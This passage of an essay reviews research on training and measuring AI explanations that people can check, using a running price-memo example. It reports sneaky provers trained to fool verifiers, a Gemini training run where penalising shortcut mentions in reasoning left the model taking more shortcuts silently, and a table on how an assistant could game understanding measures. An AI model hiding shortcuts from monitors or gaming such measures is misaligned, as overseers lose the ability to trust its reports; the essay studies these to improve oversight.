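| 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Either | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | Either | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover can lose the most for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier, but it doesn't always. It would lose 0.2 for a wrong solution that scored 0.2 above average, and 1 for a correct solution that scored below average. It can therefore do better with a slightly convincing wrong solution than with an unclear correct one.

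Kirchner and colleagues did this because a version that put correctness first worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles in that version, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths. A manager takes a similar shortcut by trusting a memo because it has an executive summary.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem several ways within one solution, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

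They then asked 75 people to judge solutions from the different provers, with 45 seconds for each, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. People were slower and less accurate with the prover trained only for correctness than with the starting model. The drop was largest on problems that the prover couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

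People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they could judge them about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The training therefore made the model more accurate while preserving its legibility, which is a real achievement but a more modest one than the paper's title suggests.

The test has some weaknesses. The researchers paid people for finishing, whether or not their judgements were right, and 45 seconds is very little time. Most importantly, the wrong solutions came from provers meant to give correct ones, so the test doesn't show whether people can catch errors designed to fool them.

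The only evidence on how well people catch sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues say was potentially flawed. Ten people had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions at first and a lower share later. The later solutions may have been harder to catch, but the participants may also have been tired. If the solutions did become harder to catch, making a verifier harder to fool leaves errors that are also more likely to fool people.

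### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the prover trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60% and 80%, and this gap of about 20 points is called the legibility tax.

A loss of accuracy this large is hard to justify for most purposes. Out of 1,000 problems, the more accurate prover gets 200 wrong and the checkable one gets 400 wrong. A reader of the checkable prover's answers has to catch more than half of its errors to accept fewer wrong answers than someone who accepts everything from the more accurate one, and she also gets 200 fewer right answers. If she caught 90% of the errors and kept every right answer, about 6% of the answers she accepted would be wrong, compared with 20% if she accepted everything from the other prover. A lawyer might gladly make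 that trade, but an employee who wants a quick estimate probably wouldn't.

The tax may be smaller in practice. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so making the text clear may have limited its reasoning. They could also have stopped training the other prover earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to follow. The figures come from 2024 models on grade-school maths, far easier than what leading models can do now, so they are a poor guide to the tax for current assistants.

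### From maths problems to price memos

Prover-verifier training might teach an assistant to mention elasticity. Suppose a developer had records of thousands of past price changes and what happened to sales. The sneaky prover would write memos recommending price increases that had failed, and some of the memos would leave out how customers were likely to react. The verifier could learn to give memos with that omission low scores, and the helpful prover would then get higher scores by stating an elasticity.

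The sneaky prover would then make up an assumption. A verifier given only the memo can't distinguish an invented −0.8 from one estimated from sales data. It would need access to the data, or at least to a source it could open. Otherwise the training would reward stating an assumption whether or not it had any basis.

Outcomes are also a noisy measure of whether a recommendation was right, and many questions, such as which of two employees to lay off, have no correct answer to train on. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

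### A translator for the solver's answers

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem in whatever way worked best, and another could turn the solution into something people can follow. Kim and Lee built a version of this in which they first train a *solver* for correctness alone, then leave it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and gets a reward only if it keeps the solver's final answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer.

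Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness so that the verifier has to accept a solution if it is correct, but the model doesn't have to be correct every time. This seems sensible, since an assistant can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the ones it gets right.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions got 56.9% right, a difference of about one problem. Kim and Lee's version of the older method got 22.3% right, and the untrained model 9.6%.

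The comparison with the older method probably makes the translator look better than it is. Kim and Lee note that their version of the older method didn't let the model reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

Unsurprisingly, a translator that copies the solver's answer is about as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee didn't test the more important question of whether people find the translations easier to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but a polished memo can be both and still be hard to check.

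The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. Ideally, it would make those errors easier to see, but the reward does little to encourage this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses points in proportion to its score, and one that scores below average loses a flat 2 points. Kim and Lee rescale the scores within each group of four attempts, so no score can be more than about 1.7 above average. Even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore loses fewer points than an unconvincing one.

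A different penalty might fix this. For instance, the translator could get a higher reward when the verifier gives a wrong answer a low score, as long as the translator didn't add errors of its own. Without a change like this, the translator could turn a messy wrong answer that might have made a reader suspicious into a tidy one.

### A penalty that reached the model's working

A training accident at Google gives another reason to keep the explanation separate from the working. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

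Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, it would have taken 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

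This was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model. However, Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them.

Something similar could happen if developers rewarded a model for working that users find clear and convincing. The model might leave out its doubts, its failed attempts, or the fact that it had guessed the −0.8. The working would be easier to read, but developers would learn less from it about what the model had done. It seems safer to leave the working alone and reward only the explanation written for the user. Kirchner and colleagues similarly worry that training a model's working to be legible could make the model better at hiding its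 intentions.

Google's run penalised shortcuts, not unclear writing, so the analogy is imperfect. A mild reward for clarity might do much less damage. Separating the two texts doesn't fully solve the problem if one model writes both, because training it on one can affect the other. Kirchner and colleagues found that their helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because it was the same model as the sneaky one. Using a separate model as the translator avoids this interference.

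Either way, an assistant shouldn't present the explanation as a record of its working, and developers looking for shortcuts should read the working itself.

### Rewarding what a reader can do afterwards

A verifier only has to decide whether a solution is right. A more demanding reward would depend on what readers can do only after reading an explanation. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, used a reward of this kind to train *reinforcement-learned teachers*. They gave a model a problem and its solution, and trained it to explain the connection to another model, the student. They wanted to produce training material for other models, but the reward is also relevant to assistants that explain things to people.

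The first part of the reward measures how likely the student thinks the correct solution is after reading the explanation. If *p* is the probability it gives to each word or symbol of the solution, then:

first part = average of log *p* + *α* × lowest log *p*

The lowest value matters because an average can hide one step to which the student still assigns a low probability. Suppose a solution has four parts. After one explanation, the student assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2. After another, it assigns each a probability of 0.6. The first explanation has the higher average log probability (−0.44 compared with −0.51). But adding *α* times the lowest log probability, with *α* set at 0.5 for illustration, gives totals of −1.25 and −0.77, so the second explanation scores higher.

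This part alone would be easy to exploit. An explanation that just repeated "revenue rises by $120" would make that answer very likely without teaching the student anything. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a second part, which penalises steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the solution. At each word of the explanation, they compare the predictions of the teacher, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which hasn't. The penalty again combines an average with the worst case:

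second part = average gap + *α* × largest gap

reward = first part − *λ* × second part

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose an explanation of the price memo gives the figure of 920 units without any lead-up. The teacher gives 920 a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.01. If every other possible word is counted as a single alternative, the gap is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8. If the explanation first says that a 10% price rise cuts sales of 1,000 units by 8%, the student might give 920 a probability of 0.8, which reduces the gap to about 0.04. The reward is therefore higher when the explanation includes the step that the polished memo leaves out.

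The method worked well for teaching other models. A student model with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three maths and science tests after training on the teacher's explanations. The same model averaged 46.6% when trained instead on edited explanations from DeepSeek R1, and 39.2% without either kind of training. The advantage over training on R1's explanations is small, and on one of the tests it amounts to a single problem out of 30. But the teacher also had only 7 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1.

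The reward also seems to measure something useful. When the researchers sorted explanations into 16 groups by reward, students trained on the higher-ranked groups generally did better (a correlation above 0.89). But these students learned from additional training on many explanations, whereas an employee might read one explanation once.

### Tutoring a simulated student

A developer could extend this reward to whole conversations. The assistant would discuss a problem with a simulated student, then be rewarded based on how well the student solved a related problem alone. After a conversation about raising the price to $11, for example, the student might be asked what would happen at $12. An assistant that had explained how to get from an elasticity to a number of sales would earn a higher reward than one that had only supplied the answer for $11.

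The reward should depend on improvement, because some students would have succeeded anyway. The assistant could earn 0.4 for raising a student's chance of solving the second problem from 30% to 70%, but only 0.05 for raising it from 90% to 95%, however much the student seemed to enjoy the conversation. The developer could also reduce the reward for each message, so that the assistant learns not to spend 40 minutes explaining a point that takes five.

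Two other approaches don't need a simulated student. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sonkar and colleagues that used people's preferences to train models to guide learners with smaller questions instead of giving answers. This still trains models on approval, but people approve of a way of teaching, not just an answer.

Pappone and colleagues rewarded a model for writing explanations similar to those of human tutors on questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. A small model measured how close each explanation was in meaning to the tutor's. The researchers also rewarded the right answer, the right format and including some reasoning. Ratings from three other models imply that the trained model's explanations would beat the original model's in about 62% of comparisons.

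Similarity to a good explanation is only weak evidence that an explanation is good. A memo with an elasticity of −1.2 could be worded almost identically to one with −0.8, yet support the opposite recommendation. The reward for right answers would help, but only when somebody knows the right answer. The study also included no learners, so it doesn't show that the new explanations teach anyone more.

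### When the student is a model

Model students cost little to use and don't tire, but they differ from people in ways that could spoil the assistant's training. For example, a student model's training data probably covers price elasticity many times, so a brief hint may be enough for the model to reach the answer, while the employee may need the definition first. Telling the model to act like a beginner changes its writing without removing that knowledge.

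Simulated students also don't get bored, whereas real pupils may want to leave, as a tutor in the LearnLM trial noticed. A simulated student can read six pages about a $120 increase in revenue, so training an assistant with one does little to make its explanations brief. Cetin and colleagues found that their teacher model produced repetitive or overly long explanations when they didn't balance the parts of the reward properly.

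An assistant can also learn to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and produced some very strange solutions. On a problem about the age of a girl's father, the prover wrote several sentences offering to explain "useful concepts", then answered 385 dollars instead of 45. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work well either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Even after several rounds, new provers trained specifically to attack verifiers of the usual size could still fool them. Verifiers ten times larger held out much better.

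Using several different student models would help, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. But it wouldn't help with weaknesses that all the models share and people don't have.

Even with human students, the teacher's reward would still depend on the student reaching the solution that the teacher was given. If that solution is wrong, the teacher is rewarded for teaching the error effectively. Prover-verifier training at least includes wrong solutions and rewards the verifier for rejecting them. Training on explanations could also include wrong solutions and reward the assistant when the student notices that something is wrong.

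### Training on what people understand

None of these four methods used a person's understanding as the reward. Kirchner and colleagues tested people only after training, and the other three teams didn't test people at all.

Cost is part of the reason, but it may not be the main one. Cetin and colleagues' training run scored about 128,000 explanations. If people spent five minutes reading each one and answering a question about it, the work would take nearly 10,700 hours and cost about $213,000 at $20 an hour. A university laboratory would struggle to pay that, but a large AI company could easily afford it. 500 people working at once would finish in about 21 hours.

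The harder problem is that people remember what they learn. After reading one good explanation of elasticity, a participant may answer the question about the next explanation correctly even if that explanation is bad. The flawed pilot may have had the same problem, since its participants could improve with practice. A developer would need a new person for nearly every explanation of the same topic, whereas a model can start fresh each time.

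As a compromise, developers could test a few thousand people, each on a few unrelated topics, and train a model to predict from an explanation whether a reader could answer a new question. They could then use the model's predictions as the assistant's reward. The assistant would probably learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as it can with a model that predicts approval. Developers would therefore have to test new people on the latest explanations after each round of training and retrain the predictor on the results.

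## How to measure whether an assistant supports understanding

Developers need a way to measure people's understanding before they can reward an assistant for improving it. Asking readers whether a memo is clear takes almost no effort, while questioning each of them in person, and again two weeks later, takes a lot. The table lists measures from least to most effort.

| Measure | With the price memo | What it misses |
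|---|---|---|
| Ratings of clarity | "How well do you understand this memo?" | Whether the reader is right about that |
| Planted errors | Put a wrong elasticity in some memos and count how many readers accept them | Whether people understand the memos they rightly accept |
| Changed assumptions | "What happens to revenue if the elasticity is −1.2?" | Whether the reader would have thought to doubt the −0.8 |
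| Questions without the AI | "Why would we lose only 80 sales?" | Whether the understanding lasts |
| A delayed test | A similar problem about another product, two weeks later | Whether the reader could have defended the first memo at the time |

### Feeling sure of an answer

Users' ratings are easy to collect, but they can rise a lot when understanding hardly changes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. People predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The explanation always came second, so some of either change might come from seeing the question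 twice. Bertina and Shakeri describe a similar result from Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

Ratings are sometimes less misleading than this. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 people rated their understanding of code they had written alone and code they had produced with AI. Those who gave higher ratings also worked faster on mutations, which are small deliberate changes to code. But 18 of the 33 rated both pieces of code the same, although everyone agreed in interviews that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Ratings can help a developer find a confusing paragraph, but they are a poor way to compare how well two assistants prepare people.

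### Error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?*, from April 2026, turns error verifiability into a score of how well an answer's reasons help readers judge it. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing any reasons. This sorts the answers into four groups:

| | Rater misjudged it without reasons | Rater judged it correctly without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | FP | TN |
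| Right answer | FN | TP |

A rater then judges each answer with the reasons attached. If each abbreviation stands for the share of that group judged correctly this time, the score is:

v_bal = (FP + TN + FN + TP) / 4

Suppose raters who see the reasons catch 10% of the wrong memos they had missed before and 60% of those they had caught. They also accept 80% of the right memos they had doubted and 98% of those they had accepted. The score is the average of these four rates, (0.10 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.98) / 4, or 0.62. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 no matter how accurate the assistant is, the same as one who guesses.

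The researchers took 200 questions from each of five datasets. GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, and MATH500 has competition maths problems. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro test academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA has questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did the rating.

The researchers had 19 university students judge answers to 40 of the competition problems to find out whether these models could stand in for people. The students had passed a screening test and earned more for accurate judgements. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasons and 80.9% with them. The difference, about four judgements in 150, doesn't show that the reasons hurt, but they clearly didn't help much. The models' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This seems moderate, though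 the researchers call it high, and they tested it only on maths.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | v_bal | MATH500: accuracy | v_bal | MMLU: accuracy | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 | 62.4% | 0.629 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 | 62.8% | 0.648 |
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 | 56.3% | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 | 71.2% | 0.639 |
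| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 | 83.3% | 0.563 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 | 77.1% | 0.590 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 | 71.6% | 0.539 |

The more accurate models usually scored lower, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Llama4-Maverick was an exception on MATH500, where it had the highest score and was right 90% of the time.

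Some of the low scores rest on very little evidence. A model that answers 98% of 200 questions correctly gets four wrong, and those four determine half its score. Strong models also tend to fail on hard questions, where a small model would struggle to spot the mistake regardless of the explanation. But the pattern also appears on MMLU, where Grok-4 got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so a shortage of errors can't fully explain it.

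The researchers also conclude that post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, barely changes verifiability, but their figures don't support this well. They followed two small models through training on four datasets, and in all eight cases the finished assistant scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the raw model. Raters had become much better at recognising right answers, though slightly worse at confirming the errors they could already spot without reasons. Verifiability therefore rose with accuracy as these two models were trained, but among the finished assistants, the more accurate ones usually had lower verifiability. Developers therefore have to measure verifiability separately from accuracy.

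Changing the style of the explanations mostly failed to raise the score. On GSM8K, rewriting them as numbered steps, putting them in formal prose, or shortening them lowered the score for every model tested, by as much as 0.08. Adding expressions of doubt only to the answers a model was least sure of worked no better than adding them to every answer.

Two methods that added information did help. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares an answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites the explanation to expose disagreements. This raised scores on the maths datasets by 0.02 to 0.08 but did not reliably help with factual questions. In *oracle-rephrase*, a stronger model checks each claim, and the explanation includes a visible note wherever a claim is wrong or unverifiable. This raised scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA by 0.03 to 0.09. Part of the gain comes from telling the reader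 what a better-informed checker thinks, so it is evidence for independent checks as much as for explanations. In the price memo, a note that "no source supports the −0.8" would probably help more than any rewording.

A high score still wouldn't show that anyone could defend the memo, since a rater only has to say "correct" or "incorrect".

### Choosing between two assistants

Error verifiability weights right and wrong answers equally, however rare the wrong ones are. Someone choosing an assistant also has to consider how often it is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

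Suppose users of assistant A accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while users of assistant B accept 85% and 25%. B's users are much better at telling the two apart. If both assistants are right 95% of the time, 100 answers turn out like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85.5 | 80.75 |
| Right answers rejected | 9.5 | 14.25 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 1.25 |
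| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 3.75 |

B prevents 1.75 wrong acceptances but causes 4.75 needless rejections, so it is the better choice only if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless rejection (4.75 / 1.75).

For the price memo, A and B are nearly tied, with A ahead by $10 over 100 memos. Accepting a wrong memo loses $320 if the true elasticity is −1.2, which is 2.67 times the $120 gain forgone by rejecting a right one. A lawyer would have good reason to choose B, because doubting a real citation may waste ten minutes, while filing a fictitious one can cost thousands of dollars.

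The threshold depends heavily on accuracy. If *q* is the share of answers that are right, B is better when the cost ratio exceeds 0.05*q* / [0.35(1 − *q*)]. At 80% accuracy the threshold is about 0.6, so B is better even if a needless rejection is somewhat worse than a wrong acceptance. At 99% it is about 14. As assistants improve, helping users catch errors becomes less valuable for routine work, but it remains valuable where a single error would do serious harm.

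### Predicting what a model would do

*Counterfactual simulatability* is the extent to which an explanation helps somebody predict how a model would answer if the question were different. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it by having a predictor guess a model's answer to an altered question, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. They divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

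normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two patients has heart disease. The models' explanations of their own answers produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, and helped more than explanations written by other models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

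The predictors in that study were all models, not people. In the study with 28 people, explanations improved people's predictions by 2 percentage points, but they improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15 on the larger set of questions. So the 2026 results show that self-explanations often contain useful information about a model, but they give little reason to think people can use it.

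Making an explanation more fluent doesn't seem to make it more useful. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a blunt template that named the sentence a model had relied on improved another model's predictions by 10 to 17 points. A smoother version, written by a model from the same kind of evidence, improved them by about 2 points. Step-by-step reasoning improved them most, by 18 to 24 points.

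*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests explanations of mistakes that models make in ordinary use. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused the error. The researchers then tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict the effects of such changes. Training may not help much either. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used it to raise accuracy by 35 points when they had planted a cue in the question, but by only 2 points on more general changes.

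All these tests measure understanding of the model more than of its output. Suppose the assistant uses a price elasticity of −0.8 for every product. An employee who knows this can predict what it would write about a price of $12 without knowing whether customers would behave that way. To find out whether she understands the memo, a tester should ask her what would happen to revenue at that price and check her answer against the arithmetic and the sales data instead of the assistant's next reply.

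### Benchmarks for agency and overreliance

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) grade assistants' replies rather than studying users. They define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action. The benchmark covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. One model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another graded the replies of 25 assistants.

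For encouraging learning, a reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the final answer, four for asking no guiding questions, and two to five for each of several other faults. The average score was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest at 62.0%, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

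The grading seems reasonably sound. Across all six behaviours, the grader agreed with the average of several human raters more closely than individual raters did. But in each test of encouraging learning, the user asks for help without the answer, so a low score mostly shows that the assistant ignored that request. It is weak evidence of what an assistant does for an employee who just wants a memo. Under the same rubric, a memo that gave the $10,120 and stated its elasticity would lose 11 points and score zero, however well it prepared her for the meeting. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as targets.

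*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, by Ibrahim and others, proposes measuring users' behavior by tracking how much of each reply survives in their final draft, whether they open the sources, and how often they rely on planted errors. Older experiments recorded whether a person accepted a single recommendation, which doesn't fit a long conversation in which a user takes the assistant's structure, rejects half its claims and rewrites the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to check whether people achieved their goals, sometimes days or weeks later.

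Each of these records can mislead. An employee could rewrite every sentence of the memo and leave the elasticity of −0.8 unchanged, or check everything and change nothing. Outcomes also depend on luck. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting reliance on a model as overreliance when the user doesn't get the outcome they wanted. By that definition, a careful employee would have over-relied if an unforeseeable competitor ruined the price increase. A record that she opened the sales figures is better evidence that she checked the elasticity, but it doesn't show what she learned from them.

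### Testing a defence of the price memo

A trial could test this directly by giving each participant a file of past sales and one of four versions of the memo, chosen at random, and then questioning them about the memo.

| Version | What the participant gets |
|---|---|
| Polished | The recommendation and the $10,120, with no mention of elasticity |
| One line | The same memo, plus a line stating the −0.8 and the break-even point |
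| Checkable | The line, a link to the relevant sales, a test to run after the increase and the strongest counterargument |
| Lesson | The one-line memo, after a ten-minute exchange about how price affects sales |

The sales file would support an elasticity of −0.8 for half the participants and −1.2 for the other half, whose memo would therefore be wrong. Participants could use the assistant while they prepared, and would then decide whether to recommend the increase. Afterward, they would answer questions from someone playing the manager, with the memo and the file but without the assistant.

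| The manager asks | A good answer when the file supports −0.8 |
|---|---|
| Why would we lose only 80 sales? | The memo assumes an elasticity of −0.8 |
| Where does that number come from? | What happened to sales after the last price change |
| What if we went to $12? | 840 sales and $10,080, if −0.8 still holds |
| What would change your mind? | Signs that the elasticity is stronger than −0.91, such as sales below 910 |
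| Each unit costs us $6. Does that matter? | Yes, because profit would rise even at −1.2 |

The questioner should also follow up. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends asking students what goes wrong if they remove a condition from a definition, and asking them for examples at the boundary of a theorem's assumptions. It also relays a suggestion that students present their work in another form, such as a graph. A participant who can sketch revenue against elasticity and mark where it crosses $10,000 probably understands more than one who can only recite the −0.91.

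Two people would score each transcript from zero to two points per question, using a written key and without knowing which memo the participant had. Somebody would first have to remove remarks that reveal which memo it was, such as "the line at the bottom says". "I don't know, but I'd look at the last price change" should earn a point, and a confident made-up answer should earn none. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) instead counts the relevant pieces of information in people's spoken explanations of what an AI did and why. This method is easy to apply to many tasks but could favour people who talk a lot.

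The researchers should also record how long everyone spends, including the manager. If the one-line group averaged five points out of ten after six minutes and the lesson group averaged seven after 16 minutes, the lesson would have added two points but taken ten more minutes. The extra time might be worthwhile before a board meeting but not before a chat with a colleague.

Two weeks later, participants would get a new problem without the memo or the assistant. In this problem, a company sells 500 units at $20, the elasticity is −1.2, and the manager wants to charge $22. The correct answer is that sales would fall to 440 units and revenue would drop by $320. Answering the manager's questions can itself teach participants, so some extra participants should skip the questioning and take only this retest.

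The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose one version cuts acceptance of wrong memos from 60% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need to give a wrong memo to about 170 people per version. With four versions and an equal number of people given right memos, the study would need about 1,360 people. Questioning each for ten minutes would take about 227 hours. Teachers face the same problem, and scale was the most consistent objection to oral exams at the workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026).

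AI examiners could do much of the questioning. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a spoken exam for a course at New York University, where teachers had found that many students with thoughtful written projects couldn't explain a single decision in them. The AI examined two classes of about 36 students. In the exam on operating systems code, Sarne and colleagues had a model score each transcript without seeing the code, so that good code couldn't raise the score of a poor explanation. Models can also write questions about each person's own work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a check of such questions about what people's code contained, in which at least 99% had valid answer options.

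Even a large trial would only simulate a defence, because participants wouldn't lose their jobs over a bad answer. A result about elasticity also might not apply to legal briefs. Researchers could add two or three other kinds of document and repeat part of the trial with people preparing for real meetings at work.

### Simulated users

Developers could save most of this expense by having models play the employee. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with people in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. The best simulators' ratings of assistants correlated with people's at 0.7, which is high enough to rule out a clearly bad version of an assistant. But even people's ratings are a weak measure of understanding.

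*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about simulated users. The study tested AI agents on customer-service tasks with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulations also matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English less closely than other groups.

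The problem with simulated users is probably larger when researchers measure understanding. In the study with 28 people, a model judge made the same yes/no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A model playing the employee can also explain elasticity from the start. Researchers could use simulated users to find confusing questions before a trial, but they would still need real participants for the trial itself.

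### How an assistant could game the measures

An assistant trained on any of these measures could learn to raise the score without helping anyone understand.

| Measure | How the score could rise |
|---|---|
| Clarity ratings | More polish |
| Planted errors | Warnings on every answer, so that people reject more of everything |
| Predicting the model | One simple rule for every case, such as always recommending a price rise |
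| Encouraging learning | Questions in place of an answer the user needs |
| Defence questions | A script of answers for the employee to read out |

Measuring how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones reveals when an assistant attaches warnings to everything, because people will then reject more right answers too. It is harder to rule out that the assistant has given people a script to recite. A page of likely questions and answers is useful before a board meeting, but if the assistant has access to the test questions, a high score may show only that the employee can read out prepared answers. Testers should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them often.

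*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting made models' explanations look more like human reasoning but less faithful to what had changed the models' decisions. A developer who measured only how closely the explanations resembled human reasoning would have chosen the prompt that made them less faithful.

### Novices and experts

An average score can also hide opposite effects on different people. A pricing manager with 20 years' experience could answer most of the questions from her own knowledge, whichever version of the memo she got, so her high score wouldn't be evidence that the assistant helped. A new employee might gain a lot from the line about elasticity, or might not know what "elasticity" means.

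In the maths study of error verifiability, small models that had to answer immediately were right 55% of the time without reasons and 85% of the time with them. The students were already right 84% of the time without reasons, and seeing them brought no improvement. Reasons can only help people judge an answer if they add something those people couldn't work out for themselves.

A trial should therefore test participants on pricing beforehand, randomly assign the versions within each level of experience, and report results for each level. The initial test should be separate from the task used to measure improvement, to avoid the chance effect that complicated the study of ACT passages. The questions may also need to differ by level. A novice who can explain why sales fall by 80 has learned something, while an expert should be able to say whether it is reasonable to assume one elasticity for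 all the company's customers.
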